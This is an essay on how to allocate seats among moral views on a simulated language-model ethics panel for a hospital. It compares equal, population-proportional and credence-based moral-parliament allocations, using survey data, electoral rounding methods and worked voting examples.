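Dryzek and Niemeyer quote Mansbridge's *Rethinking Representation* (2003) to support the point that deliberation does not require speakers in proportion to the number of citizens who share their perspective. Her earlier article, *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), supports their case less well. It says that a representative body *deliberates* to understand which policies would be good and where interests conflict, and *aggregates*, usually by voting, to settle the conflicts that remain.

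Mansbridge uses the example of left-handed people, who should have a voice in deliberation when they know something relevant, such as how surgical instruments should be designed. In theory one left-handed speaker is enough, because it makes no difference how many people contribute the same fact or insight. But if left-handers' interests conflict with other people's and the body has to vote, they should have voting power in proportion to their numbers.

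Mansbridge then gives four reasons why, in practice, disadvantaged groups often need more than one speaker even for deliberation. They apply unevenly to personas.

- *Members develop ideas together.* A few people who share an outlook can work out a challenge to the prevailing wisdom that none of them would have reached alone. The hospital could imitate this by letting each view's two agents confer before the debate.
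- *Minorities need a critical mass.* People may keep quiet when they are alone, and others may dismiss a lone speaker as an eccentric. A persona doesn't need courage to speak, because the program gives it a turn. The other agents could still discount a view that only one of them defends.
- *Legislatures work through committees*, so a group needs enough members to cover them. A panel that holds a single debate has no committees.
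- *Groups disagree internally.* Mansbridge considers this the most important reason. Her example is two black members of Congress in the 1980s, one of whom did not support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget because he chaired the House Budget Committee, while the other condemned the State Department for refusing Yasser Arafat a visa. A Congress with both represented African Americans better than a Congress with either one alone.

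The best reason to give each view two seats instead of one is that people who share a view often disagree about how to apply it. A second copy of the same persona would mostly repeat the first. The hospital's two natural-law personas could instead be a strict one, who rejects every lie, and one who thinks that going along with a confused patient's belief is not really lying.

But not all of these reasons favour equality. Mansbridge concludes that each group will usually want representatives in proportion to its share of the population, and most real assemblies vote as well as talk. In deliberation, she would depart from proportion to make harmful or useless ideas less prominent and to guarantee a minimal presence for useful perspectives that would otherwise have none. Care ethics, with 4 per cent of the population, could need that guarantee if there were only ten seats to share. Her argument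 supports giving it a seat, but offers much weaker support for giving it as many seats as natural law.

The philosopher Iris Marion Young also gives equal seats qualified support. Young (2006), in *Representação política, identidade e minorias*, a translated chapter of her book *Inclusion and Democracy*, distinguishes people's interests and opinions from their *social perspective*, the way of seeing things they share with others in a similar social position. Two night nurses may vote differently on a rationing policy and still notice the same problems with it. Young argues that including these perspectives is a good reason to give marginalised groups special representation, even though their members disagree. But she favours proportional representation, as Suzanne Jaeger notes in a review of the book.

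Young's idea is useful for stakeholder seats. A nurse persona based on it would have experiences and questions instead of a fixed position on rationing. Dryzek and Niemeyer find perspectives too elusive and prefer discourses because researchers can measure and describe them. They would ask people how they see things, whereas Young infers this from people's place in society.

### Choosing and instructing the speakers

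If each discourse has only one representative, a discourse may lose simply because its representative is bad at arguing. Dryzek and Niemeyer call this the "lottery of talent" and suggest several representatives for each discourse. They also suspect that some discourses attract more articulate people than others, which extra representatives would not fix.

Simulated panels have a version of both problems. If the same base model plays every seat, no view gets a naturally gifted speaker, but one persona may still have better instructions than another. Seo and colleagues got vague answers from a bare instruction to argue from duty. A second Kantian seat with the same instructions would be just as vague, so different people should write the two personas, or the texts should at least differ. Bad luck, such as a weak opening speech, is easier to fix because the hospital can rerun the debate.

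The designer must also decide whether to seat strong adherents of one discourse or people who draw on several. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest there could be two parallel chambers, a Chamber of Extremism and a Chamber of Moderation, much as some parliaments have a partisan lower house and a calmer upper one. Alternatively, the moderates could listen to the partisans and then decide, as citizens' juries do with their witnesses. Dryzek and Niemeyer would lean towards moderates for a health care committee deciding whether a particular case warrants an expensive lifesaving treatment, because the task resembles a jury's. They admit that these ideas are speculative, but say that experiments to test them would be straightforward.

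Such experiments would also be easy to run in software. The hospital could have five partisan personas argue, one for each view, and then have five personas with mixed views vote. It would have to write the mixed personas carefully, because one told to weigh duty, outcomes and relationships sensibly might give much the same answer as the base model with no persona. If all five did this, the vote would only repeat the base model's answer five times.

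Dryzek and Niemeyer say that speakers must justify any change of mind in the terms of their original discourse. They describe a citizens' jury on an environmental issue that met this rule in practice. Some jurors began with a discourse that tried to calm the worries of both sides, but they ended up clearly in favour of preservation. The two discourses overlapped, so the jurors could explain the change in a way that made sense to people outside the jury who still held the original view.

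Personas can fail this test by being too loose or too rigid. A language model that agrees with the last good speech has abandoned its view without giving a reason. Zohny's lists of forbidden moves guard against this, since a Kantian persona that may not justify harming one person by the overall benefit can't switch to utilitarian reasoning. But a long enough list would also prevent the persona from learning anything. An instruction closer to what Dryzek and Niemeyer have in mind would let the Kantian change its vote if it could show that a Kantian principle, properly understood, supports the other side.

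### Equal votes for unequal followings

The obvious objection to equal seats is that they are unfair to people who hold the more common views. In the hospital example, each natural-law seat represents 23 per cent of the population and each care ethics seat 2 per cent, so a care ethicist has eleven and a half times as much voting power as a Catholic. In the vote on the comforting lie, natural law and Kantian ethics lose six to four, although 63 per cent of the population holds one of those two views. If each view's two agents vote together, care ethics decides the result whenever the other four views split evenly.

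The usual reply is that the argument for equal seats is about speaking, not voting. This reads Dryzek and Niemeyer correctly. They leave the decision rule open, mentioning voting, consensus, and "working agreements", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. They would not give any discourse a veto, and they think a chamber could just advise an elected legislature. A hospital could likewise let all five views speak equally and then leave the decision to its ethics committee.

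But many simulated debates end in a ballot with one vote per seat, and the argument from criticism doesn't justify that ballot. A defender could say that Mansbridge's rule for conflicting interests doesn't apply, because the panel is voting on what is right, and that doesn't depend on how many people hold a view. In that case, though, a view's votes should presumably reflect how likely it is to be right, and the designer in the example doesn't think the five views are equally likely.

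Equal seats are also the rule most exposed to the splitting problem, because listing a view twice doubles its seats. Weaver's experiments are evidence that three utilitarians making the same point can persuade through repetition. This weakens the defense that, when seats are for speaking, a duplicate does little harm because it adds no new criticism.

Equal representation would also apply to fringe views. Suppose somebody proposes a seat for the view that hospitals should give disabled patients lower priority because their lives are worth less. This view would have as many seats as Kantian ethics, and patients who read the transcript might reasonably conclude that the hospital considers it respectable. Mansbridge argues that the selection of representatives should work to some degree against views that are useless or harmful to everyone. Dryzek and Niemeyer ask only for *relevant* discourses,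 and expect good deliberation to weed out badly informed positions. They also warn that marginal discourses deserve particular attention where the dominant ones reflect privilege and power.

Neither answer provides a test, and the people who apply the word "relevant" will mostly hold mainstream views. A partial solution is for the hospital to have a devil's advocate, an agent with no vote, present the offensive argument, labelled as a challenge the panel should be able to answer. The panel would then hear the criticism without the hospital giving the view equal standing. But this would be unfair to a sincerely held minority view that deserves a proper seat, so someone still has to decide which views get a seat and which are only presented by a devil's advocate.

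The later paper *What kind of power can citizens exercise beyond the state?* argues that citizens' power through people who claim to speak for them is democratically legitimate only if citizens can authorise those people and hold them to account. A Chamber of Discourses has no elections, so nobody can vote out a bad representative. Dryzek and Niemeyer argue that accountability can instead work through communication, because representatives speak in public and must keep making sense to the people who share their discourse. This seems adequate for a body that only gives advice but weak for one that makes binding decisions, because people who stop recognising their own view in what a representative says have no way to stop the representative. A hospital using a simulated panel could do somewhat better by letting Catholic patients rewrite or withdraw the natural-law persona before the panel votes.

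## Seats in proportion to how many people hold a view

Giving every view the same number of seats gives a care ethicist much more voting power than a Catholic. Someone who finds this unfair will probably want to allocate seats by population share. The argument is that everyone affected by a decision has an equal claim to influence it, so each seat should represent about the same number of people. A view with ten times as many holders would then get ten times as many seats.

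In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) state the general principle that a group of x people out of n should control x/n of whatever is being shared out. In their example, nine of ten people hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite. They think a summary that gave both opinions equal space would mislead its readers. A panel with one seat for each opinion would be misleading in the same way.

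Allocating seats in proportion to how many people hold a view doesn't depend on which view is correct. The rule therefore suits a hospital that wants to forecast what its patients would accept, or wants them to see the procedure as fair. It is much less useful to a designer who is unsure what is right, since a popular view can be wrong.

The most literal way to apply the rule is to give every person an agent, as Low and colleagues did on their platform. Each view then gets as many agents as it has holders, and nobody has to list the views or count who holds them. But this only works if the agents differ as their users do. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase. Opinions varied more when the agent first interviewed its user about the topic. A hospital that wants a readable debate among ten agents still has to work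 out what share of people hold each view, and so has to decide whose views to count.

### Which population?

The table shows how ten seats would divide among the categories in three surveys. It uses the rounding method from the splitting example.

| Population | Shares | Ten seats |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | Christian 62%, no religion 29%, other religions 7% | 6, 3, 1 |
| The world | Christian 28.8%, Muslim 25.6%, no religion 24.2%, Hindu 14.9%, Buddhist 4.1%, other religions 2.2%, Jewish 0.2% | 3, 3, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 |
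| Philosophers | Virtue ethics 37.0%, deontology 32.1%, consequentialism 30.6% | 4, 3, 3 |

The American figures come from a Pew Research Center survey of 36,908 adults (2025). The world figures are for 2020 and come from Pew's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025). The philosophers' answers come from *Survey Results*, PhilPeople's website for the 2020 PhilPapers Survey.

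Christians have a majority on the American panel, but on the world panel Christians and Muslims have three seats each and Hindus have two. The philosophers' panel has no religious seats because the survey question had no religious theory among its options. In the same survey, 67 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism.

The argument from equal claims favours counting the people who have to live with the decision. For a ventilator policy, that means the hospital's patients and perhaps its staff, so national figures are only a stand-in, and possibly a poor one if the hospital serves an unusual district. Counting the world's population would be easier to justify for a question such as whether to allow heritable changes to human genes. Even among those affected, a headcount ignores how much each person has at stake, so someone with severe lung disease counts the same as a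 healthy neighbour who may never need a ventilator.

Philosophers have no special claim under this argument. Counting them as experts assumes that their opinions tend towards the truth. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), who ran the survey, say in *Philosophers on Philosophy* that it is unclear whether philosophy tends towards the truth, and they decline to offer their results as a guide to it. Their respondents worked in every area of philosophy, not just ethics. Only 23 per cent of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed the survey, and outside six English-speaking countries it covered only those who publish in English.

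A hospital that can't afford a large survey might supplement a small one with a language model's predictions. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested this approach with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had chosen between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes, and language models trained on some of these choices predicted others. A random sample supplemented with these predictions represented the whole group's preferences more accurately than the sample alone. Training on people's actual choices matters because Jang and colleagues found that personas do not reliably reproduce a population's opinions.

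### Why survey answers rarely match ethical theories

Public surveys mostly cover religion or particular issues. A religion may contain an ethical theory, but its members don't necessarily follow it, and "no religion" is not a moral view.

Smith, Cooperman and colleagues (2025), in *Religion and views of right and wrong*, come closer to what the hospital needs. They report that 55 per cent of US adults think right and wrong often depend on the situation, while 44 per cent think there are clear and absolute standards. But a utilitarian could honestly give either answer, since utilitarians apply one standard everywhere and what it requires changes with the circumstances. Among Catholics, 53 per cent said that right and wrong often depend on the situation, so it is risky to count every Catholic patient as a natural-law vote. This doesn't prove that the 53 per cent reject natural law, because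 someone can think that most acts depend on the situation and a few are always wrong.

People also draw on several sources of moral guidance at once. When deciding between right and wrong, 93 per cent of Americans consider practical experience and common sense very or extremely important. The figure is 92 per cent for logic and reason, 75 per cent for scientific information and 53 per cent for religious teachings. Any method that assigns each person to one view discards most of their answers.

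Philosophers don't fit the categories neatly either, even though they know the theories by name. A third of respondents to the PhilPapers question did not choose exactly one of the three theories. About 15 per cent endorsed a combination, and 18 per cent gave some other answer, such as pluralism. The options did not include care ethics or natural law. Bourget and Chalmers also included no questions from non-Western traditions, because they found it too hard to write ones that would be familiar enough and work as multiple choice.

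How one counts philosophers who endorse more than one theory can change the seats. If a philosopher who endorses two theories counts towards both, deontology leads consequentialism by 32.1 per cent to 30.6. If only those who chose a single theory count, consequentialism leads by 21.4 per cent to 19.7. On a panel of five divided among deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics, virtue ethics gets two seats under either count. Deontology gets two and consequentialism one under the first count, and the reverse under the second.

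### Turning shares into whole seats

Suppose the hospital trusts its figures of 46, 21, 17, 12 and 4 per cent. Dividing ten seats in exact proportion would give natural law 4.6 seats and care ethics 0.4. The designer therefore needs a rounding rule, and electoral systems use several.

The method in the table above is the *largest-remainder method*. It has three steps.

1. Multiply each view's share by the number of seats. With ten seats, this gives 4.6, 2.1, 1.7, 1.2 and 0.4.
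2. Give each view the whole number in its result. This fills eight seats: 4, 2, 1, 1 and 0.
3. Give the remaining seats, one each, to the views with the largest fractions. Kantian ethics (0.7) and natural law (0.6) get one more.

This gives natural law five of the ten seats, utilitarianism and Kantian ethics two each, virtue ethics one and care ethics none. If there are only five seats, the same steps give natural law two, utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics one each, and care ethics none.

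The *D'Hondt method*, which many countries use to elect their parliaments, hands out seats one at a time.

1. Divide each view's share by 1, then by 2, then by 3, and so on. Each answer is the percentage of the population that each of the view's seats would stand for if it had that many.
2. Give the first seat to the view with the highest number, the second seat to the next highest, and continue until the seats run out.

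| Moral view | Share ÷ 1 | Share ÷ 2 | Share ÷ 3 | Share ÷ 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural law | **46** | **23** | **15.3** | 11.5 |
| Utilitarianism | **21** | 10.5 | 7 | 5.3 |
| Kantian ethics | **17** | 8.5 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Virtue ethics | 12 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Care ethics | 4 | 2 | 1.3 | 1 |

The five highest numbers, shown in bold, give a five-seat panel of 3-1-1-0-0. The third natural-law seat represents 15.3 per cent of the population, while a seat for virtue ethics would represent only 12 per cent. With ten seats, D'Hondt gives 5-2-2-1-0, the same as the largest-remainder method.

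On a small panel, the choice of method can matter a lot. D'Hondt tends to favour large groups, and here it gives natural law a majority of the five seats although 54 per cent of the population holds some other view. In the vote on the comforting lie, the seats for natural law and Kantian ethics would defeat the lie three to two under the largest-remainder method and four to one under D'Hondt.

The largest-remainder method has its own flaw, which is that adding a seat to the panel can take one away from a view. With 11 seats, care ethics, the smallest view, is due 0.44 of a seat and gets one, because two seats are left over and its fraction is the second largest. With 12 seats, it is due 0.48 and gets none, because natural law and utilitarianism now both have a fraction of 0.52. This is called the Alabama paradox, after calculations in the 1880s that gave Alabama eight seats in a House of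 Representatives of 299 but seven in a House of 300. It can't happen under D'Hondt, because adding a seat never changes who got the earlier ones.

A parliament has to round shares to whole seats, but a simulated panel could give each view one agent and count its vote as 46, 21, 17, 12 or 4. Speaking time is just as easy to divide. Boehmer and colleagues treat the length of a text as a budget that groups share in proportion to their size. By that rule, the care ethicist would get 200 words in a debate of 5,000. However, a single agent can't show the disagreements within its view.

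### Who is large enough to claim a seat

With rounding, the number of seats a small group gets depends partly on other groups' fractions. Voting theorists have looked for a guarantee that doesn't depend on them. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) studies elections that fill k places and let each voter approve as many candidates as they like. If the k candidates with the most approvals win, 51 per cent of the voters can take every place by all approving the same k candidates.

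They define *justified representation* to rule this out. With n voters and k seats, any group of at least n/k voters who all approve the same candidate must include at least one voter who approves a winner. On a ten-seat panel, the guarantee covers any like-minded tenth of the population. Care ethicists, at 4 per cent, can't count on a seat unless the panel has at least 25 seats.

Approval voting would also help with people who hold more than one view. The hospital could show 1,000 patients short descriptions of thirty possible personas and ask which ones they would be happy to have speak for them. A Catholic nurse could tick both natural law and care ethics. If 100 patients ticked the care ethicist, their group would be large enough to have a claim to a seat, even though only 40 might have named care ethics as their one view.

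This guarantee is weak. It requires only that one member of the group approves of a winner, and it doesn't entitle large groups to more than small ones. The equal panel, with two seats for every view, satisfies it. A stronger version, described in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020), gives more to larger groups. If a group makes up ℓ/k of the voters and agrees on at least ℓ candidates, at least one member must approve of ℓ or more winners. In the example, supporters of natural law could claim four of the ten seats.

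Aziz and colleagues found that only one of the rules they examined, Proportional Approval Voting, always meets the stronger version. For each possible committee, it counts one point for the first member a voter approves, half a point for the second, a third for the third, and so on, and the committee with the highest total across all voters wins. If every voter approves all the personas of one view and no others, a view's first seat adds its full share of voters to the total, its second adds half that share, its third adds a third, and so on. The result is then the same as under D'Hondt, so the rule can be seen as extending D'Hondt to people with overlapping views.

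### Letting a language model write the candidates

Approval voting still needs a list of personas, and whoever writes it may leave out the one that many patients would have liked best. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), which has the same main title as the later paper by Boehmer and colleagues, treats every statement that someone could write as a candidate. A language model writes new statements for groups of people and predicts from each person's survey answers how they would rate a statement they have never seen.

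They tried this on abortion policy, with 100 US residents and room for five statements. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Look for the statement that some 20 people would all rate most highly, judging each candidate statement by the least satisfied of its 20 best supporters.
2. Add it to the list and set those 20 people aside, since they now have a statement.
3. Repeat with the remaining 80 people, then 60, until there are five statements.

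If the model did both jobs perfectly, the result would satisfy *balanced justified representation*. Each person is assigned one statement, and each statement has the same number of people, give or take one. There must then be no group of a fifth or more of the people who would all rate a statement that was left out at or above some level, but all rate their assigned statements below that level.

The balance makes this proportional. Each of the hospital's ten seats would have a tenth of the population. The 5-2-2-1-0 panel would pass, although 7 per cent of people, including all the care ethicists, would be assigned to a seat for a view they don't hold. They are too few to claim another seat, which would take a tenth of the population. The equal panel would fail because its two natural-law seats cover only 20 per cent of the population, and the other 26 per cent who hold natural law would be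 assigned to seats for other views.

In the abortion trial, three of the five statements were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but also the view that it should be legal in cases of special hardship. To test the list, Fish and colleagues showed it to 100 new people and assigned 20 to each statement. Of the 100, 84 said that their statement captured their view excellently or exceptionally, and only one felt less than well represented.

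This is a good result, though a simpler method came close. When the researchers gave the model everyone's answers and asked for five statements, 78 people chose one of the top two ratings. The difference was clearer when they looked for groups whose members would all have been better served by a statement from the other list. The largest such group had five members for the full procedure and nine for the simple one, while a valid complaint required 20. That test compares only two lists, so it can't establish that either is balanced.

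*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes generative social choice as the only method at the time with verifiable guarantees of representation. The guarantees hold for a model that makes no mistakes, and Boehmer and colleagues calculate how much mistakes weaken them. If the model's statements attract only 80 per cent of the support that the best possible statement would, and it makes no other errors, a group may have to be 1.25 times as large for the guarantee to cover it. On a ten-seat panel, the threshold would rise from 10 to 12.5 per cent, and virtue ethics, with 12 per cent, would fall below it.

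They also built a version that needs only ordinary text about each person, and ran it on patients' drug reviews and on suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. They sampled other possible statements and checked how many would have given some group a valid complaint. The share was 5 to 19 per cent for their method, depending on the dataset, against 13 to 65 per cent when they gave a model the same texts and asked it for a proportional summary. The same model, with different instructions, supplied the ratings for this check, so the comparison would be more convincing with ratings from real people.

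A hospital could use this approach to write its personas by interviewing a few hundred patients, generating ten statements and building one persona from each. Every seat would then stand for roughly a tenth of the patients in words close to their own, and nobody would have to decide whether a given patient was a Kantian. Unlike Q methodology, the procedure takes account of how many people hold each outlook. But several of the ten statements might be nearly identical. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) adds a condition that replaces a redundant opinion with a more distinctive one whenever the seats would remain proportional. The paper compares several selection rules on real online deliberations and finds that none is best on every measure. It also warns that rules designed to find consensus can erase minority opinions.

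### When one view dominates

Proportional seats guarantee a group a share of the speaking time but not any influence over the decisions. If 51 per cent of a population held one view and its agents always voted together, that view would win every vote on a perfectly proportional panel. In the hospital example, natural law has five of the ten seats, so the other views can't outvote it, and it needs only one of their votes to win. On the five-seat D'Hondt panel, it can win without any votes from the other views.

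A defender of majority rule might answer that majorities are supposed to win, and that different questions produce different majorities. Utilitarians, for example, might lose on the comforting lie and win on ventilators. This answer works fairly well while no view has close to half the seats, but badly for a small group that loses every time, and it doesn't help people whose share rounds to zero seats.

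Many real institutions compromise by giving small groups more than their proportional share. The Treaty on European Union gives each country at least six seats in the European Parliament and at most 96. Between these limits it requires *degressive proportionality*, meaning a larger country has more seats than a smaller one but fewer per inhabitant. Germany's 96 seats each represent nearly 900,000 people, while Malta's six each represent around 90,000.

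A hospital could copy the minimum by giving every view one seat and dividing the other five by the largest-remainder method. Those five again go 2-1-1-1-0, so the full panel is 3-2-2-2-1. Care ethics has the minimal presence that Mansbridge wanted for useful perspectives. Natural law is still the largest group, but it now needs at least two other views to win a vote.

The *square-root rule* produces the same panel by a different method. It allocates seats in proportion to the square root of each view's share, which narrows the gap in seats between large and small groups.

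| Moral view | Share | Square root | Seats due | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural law | 46% | 6.78 | 3.24 | 3 |
| Utilitarianism | 21% | 4.58 | 2.19 | 2 |
| Kantian ethics | 17% | 4.12 | 1.97 | 2 |
| Virtue ethics | 12% | 3.46 | 1.65 | 2 |
| Care ethics | 4% | 2.00 | 0.95 | 1 |

Each natural-law seat now represents about 15 per cent of the population, and the care ethics seat represents 4 per cent. A care ethicist therefore has almost four times the voting power of a Catholic, down from eleven and a half times with equal seats. The vote on the comforting lie would be a tie, whereas equal seats and proportional seats produce opposite results.

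Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, argued in 1946 for weighting countries' votes in an international assembly by the square root of their populations. If a country's citizens vote independently, as if tossing coins, the chance that one citizen's vote decides the national result shrinks with the square root of the population. Weighting each delegation's vote by that square root cancels this out, so every citizen in the world has about the same influence.

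But people who share a moral view tend to agree, rather than voting independently like tossed coins. That is why the hospital can give them a common persona. When nearly all the members of a group want the same thing, giving their delegation less than its proportional weight underrepresents them. The hospital therefore has little reason to use square roots on the basis of Penrose's argument. The case for a minimum of one seat is stronger because it depends only on the value of hearing every view.

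Both compromises also make the splitting problem worse than it is under strict proportion. With square roots, three versions of utilitarianism at 7 per cent each have a combined root of 7.94, compared with 4.58 for a single view at 21 per cent. Utilitarians would go from two seats to three, and virtue ethics would drop from two to one. A minimum of one seat per view rewards splitting even more directly, since each new view on the list gets a seat.

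## Seats in proportion to credence: the moral parliament

The designer in the running example thinks natural law has only a 6 per cent chance of being correct, but every rule so far would give it at least two of the ten seats. That makes sense if the hospital wants patients to find the procedure fair. But a designer who wants to do the right thing and doesn't know what that is would presumably listen most to the views they find most plausible, and could do so by allocating seats in proportion to credence.

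The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the moral parliament in a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, while working on moral uncertainty with Toby Ord. You list mutually exclusive moral theories, give each a probability, and imagine that each sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain over issues and vote, and you do what the parliament decides. Bostrom called this a kind of metaphor that seemed to get things roughly right. His example is someone who gives 90 per cent to egoism and 10 per cent to total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of happiness. The egoists mostly get their way, but the utilitarians can give up influence on other issues to win on what matters most to them. This person might donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

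### Kira's Dinner

In a 2021 report, Newberry and Ord turned the metaphor into a fuller proposal and compared it with three rivals. Their example is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four views. Human Welfare counts only people, Vertebrate Welfare also counts pigs but not clams, and Animal Welfare counts people, pigs and clams. These three views are forms of utilitarianism, so each permits only the dinner that does the most good. The fourth view, No Pork, forbids eating pork.

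| Dinner | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Credence that it is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Yes | No | No | No | 40% |
| Linguine | No | Yes | No | Yes | 50% |
| Lentil curry | No | No | Yes | Yes | 30% |

Under My Favourite Theory, Kira should order the pork pie because Human Welfare is the theory she has the most credence in, even though she is 60 per cent sure that eating the pie is wrong. Under My Favourite Option, she should order the linguine because it is the dinner most likely to be permissible.

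Neither rule accounts for how much is at stake. If Human Welfare is right, a bad choice means a slightly less enjoyable meal, but if one of the other views is right, it may mean the slaughter of a creature that matters or the breach of an absolute prohibition. The third rival, *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, accounts for these stakes. You score each option under each theory, multiply each score by your credence in that theory, add the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Newberry and Ord give no scores but think this rule would probably favour the curry, and some invented scores show how.

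| Dinner | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | 2 | −20 | −20 | −100 | −27.2 |
| Linguine | 1 | 1 | −20 | 0 | −1.3 |
| Lentil curry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The curry wins because a 10 per cent chance that clams matter outweighs a slightly nicer meal. But if the linguine scored −5 instead of −20 under Animal Welfare, it would win with 0.2. The rule therefore works only if every theory's scores are on a common scale, and philosophers disagree about whether such a scale exists. Kira's case is fairly easy, because three of her four views measure welfare. But even two forms of utilitarianism can be hard to compare. Bostrom imagines an act that adds 5 units to total happiness and lowers average happiness by 2, perhaps by creating a person who is happy but less so than everyone else. Someone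 torn between maximising the total and maximising the average has no obvious way to weigh the 5 against the 2.

The parliament avoids such comparisons, since a theory's influence depends only on its credence. Kira's parliament has 100 delegates, divided 40, 30, 10 and 20 among four theories. Newberry and Ord think it would most plausibly choose the curry, because 60 delegates strongly oppose the pie, Animal Welfare's ten delegates also strongly oppose the linguine, and nobody strongly opposes the curry.

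They don't present this as a formal result, and it looks doubtful for a single vote. The curry is the worst dinner according to Human Welfare, so its 40 delegates would gain nothing by agreeing to it. Vertebrate Welfare's 30 also prefer linguine. The curry becomes much more likely if Kira puts several decisions to the parliament at once, because delegates who care little about dinner can then trade their votes for support on something else.

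### Bargaining in the shadow of a lottery

Allocating seats by credence, like allocating them by population share, does not protect smaller groups if a majority decides. If the hospital's designer were 60 per cent sure of utilitarianism, six of the panel's ten delegates would be utilitarians. They could win every vote, giving the same results as My Favourite Theory, and the other four delegates could influence the result only by persuading a utilitarian.

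Newberry and Ord therefore suggest *proportional chances voting*, which has three steps.

1. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise.
2. Each delegate votes for one option.
3. A lottery decides, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

Suppose 60 delegates score option A at 10 and option B at 0, and the other 40 do the reverse. Both groups score a compromise, C, at 8. Under majority rule, the 60 choose A and can ignore the other 40. If the winner is instead drawn by lottery, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote, and each group votes for its favourite, the larger group has an expected score of 6 (a 60 per cent chance of 10) and the smaller group 4. Both groups do better if they all vote for C, which guarantees each a score of 8.

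But the lottery may pick something almost everyone thinks is wrong. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss someone who could push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and who is 90 per cent sure that this would be wrong. A lottery gives a one-in-ten chance of pushing him. One of the three finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive.

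Bostrom avoids the problem by deceiving the delegates, an approach Newberry and Ord adopt. The delegates believe that a lottery will decide, so they bargain as if every vote affected the odds, but the option with the most votes always wins. Members of a real parliament would eventually notice, but you can stipulate that imaginary delegates never do.

Kira's Dinner shows how the trick can go wrong. Animal Welfare could easily persuade No Pork's 20 delegates to vote for curry, because No Pork permits both linguine and curry. The count is then 40 for the pie, 30 for linguine and 30 for curry. Delegates who expect a lottery see no danger in this, because the pie would have a 40 per cent chance however the other 60 divided their votes. But the option with the most votes wins, so Kira eats the pork pie that 60 delegates strongly oppose. Deciding by head-to-head contests would at least eliminate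 the pie, which loses to the curry by 60 votes to 40.

The trick is easy to try with language models. The designer can tell each agent that a random draw will decide the outcome, then decide it by counting votes instead. If the agents start each debate with no memory of earlier ones, they can't learn from experience that the draw never happens. A model may still recognise the trick, since descriptions of it have been online for years.

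A bigger doubt is whether expecting a lottery would change how the agents behave. The trick works only if delegates try to advance their theory and calculate the odds. Language-model agents may compromise just because they are agreeable, as they seemed to be when Anthis and colleagues asked them to draft a policy. The hospital might also struggle to explain to patients why it had lied to its panel. It could instead ask the agents to negotiate as if a draw would decide, then rerun the debate without that instruction to see whether the compromises differ.

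Many simulated panels leave no room for bargaining. Zohny's agents, for instance, cast a single ballot on fixed options, so they had nothing to trade. Allocating those seats by credence would produce a weighted vote without the bargaining that protects minority views in a moral parliament.

### The hospital's parliament

The table compares the hospital's ten seats under the two proportional rules, with the same rounding method for both.

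| Moral view | Seats by population share | Credence | Seats by credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural law | 5 | 6% | 1 |
| Utilitarianism | 2 | 40% | 4 |
| Kantian ethics | 2 | 30% | 3 |
| Virtue ethics | 1 | 14% | 1 |
| Care ethics | 0 | 10% | 1 |

In a simple vote, this panel would allow the comforting lie by six to four, but bargaining could reverse that. Suppose the hospital also asks the panel about ventilators, and the utilitarians care much more about ventilators than about the lie, while the Kantians care more about the lie. Together they have seven votes, so they could agree to give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive and to forbid the lie. Both groups might reasonably be pleased with this deal, but a patient's family might object that the rule about lying came from a deal about ventilators.

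Small parliaments also distort credences. Virtue ethics, at 14 per cent, and natural law, at 6 per cent, have one seat each, so each view's choice would have a 10 per cent chance of winning a lottery. Newberry and Ord imagine 100 delegates, one for each percentage point. They acknowledge that the idea of a fractional delegate is unclear, but a larger parliament can usually avoid the problem. A view with half a per cent credence could have one delegate out of 200. Giving each view one agent with a weighted vote would also work.

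### Whose credence?

Newberry and Ord designed the parliament for one person who is unsure what to do, so it makes sense to allocate seats by that person's credences. In the hospital's case, natural law has one seat instead of five because the designer finds it implausible. But the hospital's decisions affect thousands of people who never agreed to let the designer's opinions about moral philosophy govern their care.

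The hospital could average the credences of its ethics committee, or of its patients. If every patient were certain of their own view, the average credence in each view would equal its population share, and the two proportional rules would give the same seats. Suppose instead that everyone who holds natural law gives it 70 per cent credence and care ethics 30, while everyone else is certain. The average credence in natural law is then about 32 per cent, and care ethics rises from 4 to about 18. Averaging credences therefore takes account of doubts that a survey with one answer per person would miss.

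Researchers often use the same numbers for credence in a moral view and for the share of people who hold it. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, treat credence as a proxy for the share of people who favour a theory. Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, let extra delegates stand either for several people with the same outlook or for one person's uncertainty. The two uses have different justifications. If 46 per cent of patients hold a view, they have a claim to influence even if the designer is sure they are wrong. A 46 per cent credence is an estimate of how likely the view is to be right, and it would be the same if nobody else held the view.

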